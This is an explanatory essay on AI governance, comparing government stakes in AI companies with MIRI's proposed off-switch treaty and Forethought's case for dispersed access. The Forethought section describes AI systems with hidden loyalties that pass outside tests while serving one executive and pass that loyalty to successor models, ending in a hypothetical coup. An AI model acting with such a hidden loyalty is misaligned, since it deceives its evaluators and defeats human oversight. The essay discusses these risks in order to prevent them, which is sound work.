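The law professor Avi-Yonah (2026) explains in *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?* that companies with other businesses would have 90 days to split off their AI work, so that the public would own part of only the AI business. The same rule would forbid an AI company from sharing directors with an organisation outside the industry. Read literally, it would force OpenAI and its Foundation to stop sharing directors.

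A seven-member commission would vote the government's shares and choose as many directors as those shares allowed. The president would appoint its members from lists drawn up by the leaders of the House and Senate, with at most four from one party, and could dismiss them only for misconduct or neglect. The government's half of the votes would fall just short of a majority if every shareholder voted, but some never do. If holders of four-fifths of the other shares voted, the commission would cast about 56% of the votes.

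The directors the commission chose would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, the environment and financial solvency, even at the expense of profit. The bill doesn't rank these goals. It also forbids the commission from using its votes to coordinate how competitors behave. This sensibly guards against price-fixing, but it might also stop the commission from making every developer delay a dangerous kind of model at once, which is how owning half of each company would help safety most.

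Sanders expects the fund to be worth $7 trillion. The bill would let Congress spend 5% of the fund's value each year, or about $350 billion, which is roughly $1,000 per American if Congress paid it all out in cash. The source of that cash is less clear, because the bill bars payments that would require the fund to sell shares, and young AI companies rarely pay dividends. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Sanders's Senate office, adds that companies, not the government, would bear any losses. The government would have paid nothing for the shares, but if they halved in value, the amount available for households would also halve.

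### What each kind of stake confers

| Instrument | Share of profits | Say over decisions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-voting shares | yes | almost none | Amazon and Google at Anthropic |
| Voting shares | yes | depends on what the shares may vote on | the government at Intel |
| Warrant (a right to buy shares later at a fixed price) | only after buying | none until then | the government at American airlines, 2020 |
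| Board seat | none | one vote, and access to board papers | Open Philanthropy at OpenAI |
| Golden share | none | a veto over listed decisions | the government at US Steel |
| Full nationalisation | all | all | Britain's Northern Rock bank, 2008 |

The US government acquired most of its earlier stakes in companies through rescues. It took majority ownership of Continental Illinois, a failing bank, in 1984, and bought shares in banks and General Motors during the financial crisis. Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* explains that the government generally planned to sell once the emergency had passed. The Treasury sold its last General Motors shares in 2013, having lost more than $10 billion on the rescue. Klaassen argues that the government is making its recent purchases to gain control and has no plan to sell.

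Nationalising a leading developer would be much harder than buying a few per cent of one. The Constitution requires the government to pay fairly for property it takes, and OpenAI and Anthropic together would have cost about $1.8 trillion at their July 2026 valuations. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills without authority from Congress. Opponents of the Sanders bill would probably argue that its tax is a seizure without payment. The government also could not make a company's researchers stay, even if it lawfully owned all the shares.

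### Intel and US Steel

The US government bought 433 million Intel shares for $8.9 billion and became the company's largest shareholder. It paid $20.47 a share, when the market price was about $24.80. Much of the money came from grants it had already promised Intel under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises American chip factories.

The US government's 9.9% stake in Intel came with no board seat and no right to inside information, and the government agreed to vote with Intel's directors on most matters. It also received a warrant to buy another 5% at $20 a share, but only if Intel gives up majority ownership of its factory business. If Intel's shares then stood at $50, the government could buy them at a $30 discount, at the other shareholders' expense. The warrant therefore penalizes Intel for selling the factories, and it restricts the company's conduct more than the 9.9% stake does.

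About a third of the government's Intel shares are in escrow until Intel reaches milestones in a Pentagon chip programme, according to Fortune's *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes* (2026). The deal also removed the government's right to reclaim an earlier $2.2 billion grant or to share in the resulting profits. Officials therefore gave up conditions they could have enforced in exchange for shares they had promised to vote as Intel's board wished.

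At US Steel, the government has no claim on profits but far more control over decisions. It obtained a golden share in June 2025 as a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy the company. The share, which has no expiry date, lets the government appoint one director and veto several kinds of decision, including closing or idling plants, moving the headquarters, sending jobs abroad and cutting a promised $11 billion investment. Three months later, US Steel announced it would close its works in Granite City, Illinois, which had 800 employees. The administration objected under the golden share, and the company backed down.

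*White House Secures Corporate Governance Interest in the United States Steel Corporation* (2026), an unsigned comment in the Harvard Law Review, defends golden shares as a welcome tool and argues that the one in U.S. Steel would survive in court. The government obtained it under a law on foreign takeovers that bars courts from reviewing the president's finding of a security threat. That law would not apply to an AI company with no foreign buyer or investor, so a president would need the company's consent or a new law to obtain a golden share in it.

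A golden share in a developer could let the government veto selling the company to a foreign owner, publishing model weights or abolishing a safety committee. It would be harder to use than the one at US Steel, because outsiders may not know that a company is training a dangerous model, whereas a steelworks closure is public. The wording would also matter, since a veto over "idling", copied from US Steel, might let officials forbid a developer to pause a risky model. In the Pentagon dispute, a veto over ending supply to the military would have given Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth much of what he wanted.

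### Why 5% of OpenAI would bring income but no control

If OpenAI gave the government new ordinary shares equal to 5% of the company, the government would receive $500 million from a later dividend of $10 billion. Its stake would rise from $42.6 billion to $50 billion if OpenAI's value rose from $852 billion to $1 trillion.

A government with a 5% stake in OpenAI couldn't choose any of its directors, because the OpenAI Foundation appoints all of them through a separate class of shares. If the government thought a new model was unsafe, it couldn't instruct a director or vote on the release. Doubling the stake to 10% would double the government's dividends but give it no more control. Variant's *AI Governance* gives the contrasting example of Patagonia, a clothing company where a trust with 2% of the equity holds all the votes.

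Under Delaware law, a 5% shareholder with a proper reason could inspect board minutes and certain other records, and 5% is more than enough to sue over neglect of the company's mission. These rights could help after a decision, but they are too slow to stop a release planned for next week.

Issuing new shares would also shrink every existing shareholder's stake by a twentieth. The Foundation's stake would fall from about 22% to 20.9%, a loss of roughly $9 billion at the March valuation, so a charity would pay for part of OpenAI's gift. If the fund paid out 5% of its value each year, each American would get only about $6 a year.

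### Buying influence for safety

Donors tried to buy influence over AI companies before politicians did. In 2017, Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025) announced a $30 million grant to OpenAI, to be paid over three years. It wrote at the time that it was making the grant less for what the money would fund than for the chance to help shape OpenAI's approach to safety and governance. Open Philanthropy's director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board.

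Open Philanthropy also disclosed that Karnofsky shared a house with two of its advisers, the OpenAI researchers Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, and was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. These ties probably gave him a better view of the company than most outside directors have, but they also made it harder for him to judge it independently.

Karnofsky was a director of OpenAI when it published its charter in 2018 and when it put its new for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit's control in 2019. The extent of his influence on either decision is not public. He left the board in 2021, after the Amodeis had left to found Anthropic. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board that year and later voted to dismiss Altman.

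The blogger Benjamin Hoffman objected in 2017 that Open Philanthropy was paying a very high price for one seat on OpenAI's board. Later critics thought the grant had lent credibility to a company that then sped up the race in AI. Open Philanthropy does not appear to have published a detailed review of the grant's results. The price looks low beside the $1 billion that Microsoft invested in 2019 without getting a seat. But the influence lasted only while sympathetic directors stayed on the board, and in 2023 their votes were not enough to keep Sam Altman from returning as chief executive.

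Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, was an early investor in DeepMind and led Anthropic's first funding round, of $124 million, in 2021. He has said he wanted a voice on safety and hoped to take the place of investors who cared only about profit.

Tallinn's influence as a DeepMind shareholder ended when Google bought the company in 2014. Google had promised DeepMind's founders an ethics board and a ban on military use. It never disclosed who sat on the board, and in 2025 it dropped its own pledge not to develop AI for weapons. Tallinn's money also helped start Anthropic, a developer that takes safety seriously, but this added a competitor to the race, and he has called the company a form of proliferation. In 2023 he signed a public letter asking all developers to pause the training of more powerful models for six months, but Anthropic did not pause. After Altman returned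 to OpenAI that November, Tallinn told the news site Semafor that the world "should not rely on such governance working as intended".

Shares can also pass to an owner with different aims. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder Sam Bankman-Fried was a prominent donor to AI safety, put about $500 million into non-voting Anthropic shares. After FTX went bankrupt, its administrators sold the shares, and the largest buyer was a company linked to Mubadala, a sovereign wealth fund in Abu Dhabi.

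### A regulator with shares in the company

Supporters of public ownership mainly argue that voting shares would give the public democratic control over AI companies and that dividends would spread the gains. Schneier and Sanders (2026) set out both arguments in *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* before rejecting the plan. (Nathan Sanders, the co-author, is a data scientist, not the senator.) Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, say that critics of the recent deals overlook their civic benefits. Directors appointed by a public owner would also see plans and safety reports that companies keep from outsiders.

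That last benefit depends on the terms of the stake. The government's shares in Intel do not require the company to show it anything. A law can require the same documents from every developer, including those in which the government owns no stake.

The main objection to government stakes is that a government loses money when it strictly regulates a company it partly owns. If a safety order cut OpenAI's value by 10%, a 5% stake would lose about $4.3 billion and a 50% stake about $43 billion. Schneier and Nathan Sanders warn that a government with a stake has a reason to protect its investment. They prefer publicly built AI and taxes on the energy AI uses.

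The government already has a financial interest in AI companies because it taxes corporate profits at 21%, which gives it a larger share of those profits than a 5% stake would. Taxes give it no reason to prefer one developer over another, but a stake in OpenAI alone would. The Commerce Department, which holds the government's Intel shares, also issued the order that took Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market in June. If the department had owned part of OpenAI at the time, it would have gained from shutting down a competitor's product, and Anthropic could reasonably have doubted its motives.

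Personal interests add to the problem. Fortune reports that accounts in Trump's name began buying Intel shares in March 2026, months after the government's purchase had pushed up the price. Nobody has alleged insider trading, and the White House says his children manage the trust that holds his assets. *Trump's Sovereign Wealth Fund Brings High Stakes and Serious Risks* (Feldstein and Vittori, 2025) warns that sovereign wealth funds elsewhere have led to corruption. R Street Institute's *The Siren Song of the Golden Share* (2026) predicts that even minority stakes will lead to cronyism and stagnation.

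Control of government-held shares passes to whoever wins the next election. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) warned Republicans that tolerating Trump's purchases could give Democrats direct control over boardrooms. The Sanders commission poses the same risk in reverse, because four members from one party could vote half the shares in every large American AI company. The bill's protection against dismissing members is weaker than it looks, because the Supreme Court has been giving presidents more freedom to remove such officials. An administration that wanted AI for surveillance could then replace directors who refused to provide it, without the public fight that followed the government's ultimatum to Anthropic.

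Companies also face uncertainty. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, has already questioned the Intel purchase. One fund manager who owns Intel shares told Fortune (2026) that he had not bought more because he did not know what would happen if the government pulled out.

### Keeping the money apart from the oversight

In *Scaling Sovereign Wealth*, Wu (2026) asks which forms of ownership redistribute AI's gains and which strengthen public oversight. Non-voting shares pay the public without giving officials influence over the company, while a golden share provides that influence but pays nothing. Ordinary voting shares do both, which creates a conflict of interest.

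To share the gains, Congress could tax the profits of all large AI companies or require non-voting shares from each of them on the same terms. An independent fund should hold any shares and gradually exchange them for a broad mix of investments, so that its income would not depend on AI companies. Omarova (2026) compares public investment bodies in Norway, Germany and Singapore and argues that their design is central to whether such policies succeed. Norway's sovereign wealth fund invests only abroad and may hold at most 10% of a company's voting shares, which keeps it out of board decisions at companies that Norway regulates. An American fund built on American AI shares could not invest only abroad, so it would have a greater need for its shares to be non-voting.

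The existing stakes should move to such a fund as well. FPRI's *America Incorporated* (2025) recommends a single dedicated fund because case-by-case management is inadequate for a growing portfolio. A fund would at least take the Intel shares away from the department that licenses chip exports. But FPRI also wants the fund to serve industrial strategy, which would bring back the temptation to favour companies in which it holds shares. The fund should have to sell each stake by a set date or explain to Congress why it has not.

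Congress should oversee AI by giving a regulator the power to inspect every leading developer, whoever owns it, and to block dangerous models. In another post, the Cato Institute (2026) calls for general rules instead of deals between the president and individual companies. Supporters of public ownership can reply that companies may lobby to weaken a regulator, whereas a government-appointed director votes on the company's board. But that director can be just as open to pressure, and works out of public view.

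A golden share would be a reasonable addition for decisions that a rule cannot cover in advance, such as the sale of a developer. It should list a few vetoes, come with a right to the information needed to use them, and expire unless Congress renews it. An agency with no claim on the company's profits should hold the share and publish its reasons for each veto, and the company should be able to challenge a veto in court. Officials who take part in these decisions, including the president, should not own shares in any affected company.

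## An off switch for AI or dispersed access: two opposed proposals

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, wants governments to build an "off switch" that could halt dangerous AI development everywhere. A regulator in Washington could not do this alone, because it could block a dangerous American model but not stop a Chinese company from training one. Forethought, another research group, worries more about who would control the strongest systems. It wants several independent parties to have access to them, so that no small group can use AI to take over a country.

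### Why MIRI wants an off switch

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) defines an off switch as the technology, law and institutions that a legitimate authority would need to halt dangerous AI worldwide. Governments could build it without agreeing to use it, but MIRI wants them to use it, first for a pause of months or years and then for a moratorium that might last decades.

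The reason is that MIRI's researchers think artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that is much better than people at all mental work, would take control from people and probably cause their extinction if it had the wrong goals. Developers train a model by automatically adjusting billions of weights rather than writing its goals by hand, and nobody can yet reliably read from the weights what the model will pursue. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes catastrophe as the most likely result if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods.

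Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) write in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that many experts put the chance of extinction nearer 10%, and argue that even this would justify a halt. The need for a halt then depends largely on whether safety research can catch up without one. Some developers hope that AI will do that research for them, but MIRI replies that an AI good enough to solve the problem may already be too dangerous to trust with it.

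Barnett and Scher rated four possible courses by the risks they carry. "Lock-in" means a lasting bad order, such as a global dictatorship.

| Course | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | low | low | low | medium |
| One US national project | high | low | high | high |
| Light regulation, as now | high | high | medium | medium |
| Rivals sabotage each other's AI | medium | low | high | medium |

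These are judgements rather than measurements, but MIRI's own researchers rate the off switch no better than the present course on lock-in, the danger closest to Forethought's concern.

### From finding the chips to halting training

Scher and colleagues turned the idea into a draft treaty in which the United States and China would lead a coalition open to other countries. Within 120 days, members would bring every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into declared and monitored sites. Governments would search for undeclared clusters using sales records, electricity use, satellite images and whistleblowers. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely.

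Inspectors would then check what the chips were doing. Companies could keep running existing models, but the rules for training would depend on how many operations it used.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | no approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | US and Chinese inspectors must both approve, after seeing the code and data |
| More than 10²⁴ | prohibited, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine |
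| More than 10²³ on a model that predates the treaty | prohibited |

The upper limit is low enough that DeepSeek could not lawfully repeat the training run for its V3 model, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. The draft exempts clusters smaller than sixteen H100s because even sixteen, working efficiently, would need about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴.

Limits on chips would weaken over time, because better methods cut the computing needed to reach a given ability by about two-thirds a year. After one year of such progress, 16 chips could do the two-year job in eight months. A post by MIRI, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), suggests a much faster rate, which would shorten the job to 12 days. The draft therefore bans research into better general training methods and more efficient AI chips. Inspectors would interview researchers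 and track where they worked. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading AI companies have only about 5,000 technical researchers.

An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would govern the treaty by consensus. A technical body under it would track chips, receive declarations and pause training runs that looked dangerous. Members would normally respond to a violation with sanctions, but as a last resort they could sabotage a project, seize its chips or bomb its data centre. A country could leave with a year's notice, but during that year it would have to give up or disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment.

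### How a few people could seize a country

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, begins by observing that even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse an order. AI that could replace these people would remove that check. The paper focuses on systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy and hacking.

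One risk factor is AI that is openly loyal to a leader. A president might insist that military robots obey the commander-in-chief, without anyone settling what the robots should do if an order is illegal. A second risk factor is AI with a hidden loyalty, which could behave normally in tests while working for the executive who had it trained. The third is exclusive access, where only a few people can use the most capable systems. Those people could use the systems to plan a takeover, break into military networks or design weapons in secret.

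Forethought combines all three in a story set in 2030. The US government merges leading AI development into one project under a director, Nathan Reeves. He gradually replaces its researchers with AI systems that answer only to him, so no human colleague is left to object. He has these systems build a hidden loyalty to him into their successors, and each generation passes it on to the next. Outside testers find nothing because nobody else has AI good enough to detect it. The armed forces buy drones, tanks and communications networks that the project designed. When the president moves towards a wider war, Reeves orders combat robots to surround the White House and declares himself head of state.

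The scenario depends on things that do not yet exist, above all armed forces that can fight without soldiers. Forethought also concedes that the hidden loyalties researchers could create in 2025 were crude and easy to find. But a plotter would not need to control the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept the others from intervening. The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, an interview with Davidson, estimates a 10% chance of an AI-enabled coup over the next 30 years. There is no record of similar events to check that figure against.

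### What Forethought would share, and with whom

Dispersed access does not mean publishing every model's weights. Forethought would share each ability according to the harm it could do.

| Ability | Who should have it |
|---|---|
| Strategy and general intellectual work | the public if possible, otherwise many groups, including all political parties |
| Hacking | first the people who secure critical systems, then others |
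| AI research | the developer's employees and outside auditors |
| Weapons design | very few people, supervised by several government bodies |

Anthropic followed roughly this order for hacking when it gave Claude Mythos Preview to defenders first, although it chose them itself.

Forethought wants armed forces to buy AI from several suppliers that use different developers' models. If the suppliers all used one developer's model, a hidden loyalty in it could end up in every company's drones. Forethought also says no single person should command enough autonomous weapons to stage a coup. Large groups of weapons could require approval from several officers, and each weapon should have a simple remote shut-off that does not depend on the AI's judgement.

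Developers should also disclose what their models can do, who uses them, for what purpose and with how much computing power. Where publishing this would be dangerous, they should still tell employees, officials, auditors and legislators from every major party. Auditors would need access to the training data, the code and the model's internal workings to look for hidden loyalties. A developer could record a digital fingerprint of the weights after training and store it in several places, so others could detect later tampering.

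Forethought advises governments not to merge AI development into one project unless other dangers require it. A single project would have no equally capable competitor to audit it, and every ministry would depend on the same supplier. But merging could end a race between companies, allow more spending on safety and make the model's weights harder to steal. MIRI also opposes a national race to superintelligence, so the two groups agree that one unchecked American project would be dangerous.

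### The arithmetic of sharing

Suppose that five organisations each have a system that could cause a disaster, and each has an independent 10% chance of abusing it. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. If a system works only when all five consent, all five would have to abuse it, and the chance of that is 0.1⁵, or 0.001%.

Joint consent can also block a good request, because a holder may refuse it. The last column assumes that each holder has a 10% chance of doing so.

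| Approvals needed | Chance of a harmful use | Chance of blocking a good use |
|---|---|---|
| any one of five | 41% | 0.001% |
| any three of five | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| all five | 0.001% | 41% |

The 41% in the first row is the risk of disaster if a single abuse is enough to cause one. That assumption is reasonable for releasing an engineered virus or building a superintelligence that escapes control, but less so for a coup, because the other four organisations could use their own systems to resist. A single holder with no opposition has a 10% chance of seizing power if every attempt succeeds. With five holders, someone is much more likely to try, but if each attempt had a one-in-five chance of success, the total risk would be slightly lower, at 9.6%.

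It therefore makes sense to restrict abilities that one reckless user could use to cause a catastrophe, and to share those that are dangerous mainly because they give one group an advantage over everyone else. AI research is the hardest case because it is dangerous in both ways. MIRI would stop much of it, while Forethought would make sure enough people could see and check it.

The choice also depends on how bad each outcome would be. Someone who thinks extinction is ten times as bad as a coup should reject a measure that cuts the risk of a coup by five percentage points if it raises the risk of extinction by more than half a point.

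The weakest assumption in the calculation is that the holders go wrong independently. Suppose there is a 5% chance that all five go wrong together, because one government can give them all orders or they share a software flaw. If each holder's total risk is still 10%, the chance that at least one goes wrong falls to about 28%. But the chance that all five do rises from 0.001% to 5%, so joint consent protects far less than it seemed to. Such a shared cause is realistic, since all five hyperscalers, for instance, are American and answer to the same government.

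*Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) argues that dividing power helps only if no single coalition can disable every route to recovery, a stricter test than counting how many hold power. For example, a country might be able to stop a rogue system through a court, a cloud company or the army. If one president could dismiss the judges, threaten the company and command the army, the country would have no independent way to stop it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise argues that neither concentrated nor widespread access is automatically safe, because the result depends on whether people can contest decisions and hold those in power to account.

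### Easy to stop, hard to start

Requiring fewer people to stop a system than to start it would meet part of both groups' aims. MIRI's draft already does this to some extent. A monitored training run needs written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, but the technical body can order a pause. Its director-general can also tighten the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council agrees to keep it.

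But people can abuse a stop button too. If five parties could each shut a system down, and each had an independent 10% chance of doing so wrongly, the chance of a wrongful shutdown would be 41%. Scher and colleagues mention "mutual killswitches", which would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's clusters. In a serious quarrel over something else, either country could use them to cripple hospitals and businesses that relied on those chips. It would be safer to let any party stop a system for, say, a week, but require a second party's agreement to extend the stop.

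Engineers could build joint approval into chips and models. Some export-control proposals envisage chips that need a signed permit to run, and such a permit could require signatures from any three of five authorities. A developer could also encrypt a model's weights and split the key into five parts, any three of which would unlock them. Both safeguards would fail if someone stole an unlocked copy and ran it on ordinary chips.

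Forethought cites the 1943 Quebec Agreement as a model for sharing decisions between countries. Britain and the United States promised not to use an atomic bomb against anyone else without each other's consent, and Britain gave its consent in July 1945. But only the Americans had the bombs, and Britain gave up its veto in 1948. A right of consent is therefore likely to last longer if its holder controls something the other side needs.

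One option in MIRI's draft treaty is to put important data centres in third countries, which could seize or destroy them if a member left the treaty. A host would gain a veto of its own, and a powerful neighbour might bribe or invade it. Spreading the sites over several hosts would reduce that danger but give inspectors more places to watch.

MIRI's draft also suggests that development might eventually resume in one globally monitored project. Forethought's conditions for a central project would then be essential. Forethought wants legislators, courts and ideally allied countries to oversee any such project, several organisations to sell access to its models, and no single official to have too much power.

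Audits open to legislatures would be harder to combine with the draft. Scher and colleagues suggest borrowing secrecy practices from intelligence agencies, including a rule that recipients may not pass on shared information without the originator's permission. That rule can apply even to oversight bodies. A treaty should instead guarantee that a small group of legislators from all major parties can see the chip registers, approvals and shutdown orders. They would not need model weights or training methods, so a leak would do limited damage.

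### Deadlock, hidden chips and enforcement

The draft is most vulnerable to deadlock when a member of the Council is under suspicion. Inspecting a suspected secret site requires the Council's consensus, so China could veto an inspection in China and the United States could veto one in the United States. Scher and colleagues answer that each country would also run its own intelligence effort and receive everything the technical body learns. A member could also take forceful action without the Council's permission. But that would replace a deadlock with a possible attack, and an attacker on the Council could apparently veto any finding against itself.

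The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which the draft partly models its inspections, has a better rule, under which an inspection of this kind goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote against it. With that rule, neither country on a council of two could block an inspection of itself. However, no member of the convention is known to have used the procedure.

Verification would be difficult even with full cooperation. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably find data centres with 10,000 H100-equivalents, but are unsure about those with 1,000. A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s running at 40% of its peak speed would reach the prohibited 10²⁴ operations in 29 days. Epoch AI estimates that the world had about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so inspectors who found 99% of them would still miss 200,000.

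Supporters can reply that a run just over the limit would produce a model weaker than many already in use. A secret attempt at superintelligence would probably need far more chips and staff, and any staff member might report it. Verification therefore looks more promising against a large secret project than against every illegal training run. It would be much less promising if a small team found a way to train powerful models on a few chips.

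The draft also has much firmer rules for training models than for running them. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that existing models could do little to advance superintelligence through their own work. That judgement is now out of date because Anthropic already relies on AI to speed up its AI research. A halt today would have to limit what existing models do, which Scher and colleagues acknowledge would require more invasive controls.

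The nuclear non-proliferation treaty is a discouraging precedent for enforcing MIRI's treaty against outsiders. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined it and built nuclear weapons, and North Korea left it and did the same. Even one such failure would defeat the purpose of MIRI's treaty. Its coalition would withhold chips and chipmaking machines from non-members, which would give most countries a strong reason to join. This would work less well against the United States or China, which already have large stocks of chips, as well as nuclear weapons to deter an attack on their data centres. The treaty could therefore last only while both countries wanted it.

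Governments do not yet want an off switch. When Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) published their proposal in conference proceedings in July, they still said that the political will did not exist. A memo that MIRI updated in October collects Chinese statements since 2017 supporting global AI governance, but a government can support talks without being ready to admit American inspectors. Scher and colleagues suggest starting with secure communication channels, confidential lists of data centres and advance notice of large training runs. These steps would be useful even if no halt followed, and sharing the information with legislators would also serve Forethought's aims.

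Forethought's safeguards would also be hard to enforce, because the people they are meant to restrain could remove many of them. Its researchers reply that a leader cannot change a supplier's contract alone, and that many people who might seize power would try only if it were easy. But contracts are a weaker safeguard when a government has several suppliers. Having several protects it from one disloyal developer, but also lets it replace a developer that refuses an order, as the Pentagon turned to OpenAI when Anthropic refused its terms. A ban on using AI in a coup would therefore have to be a law that covered every supplier, and courts and legislators would need to be able to see whether the armed forces were obeying it.
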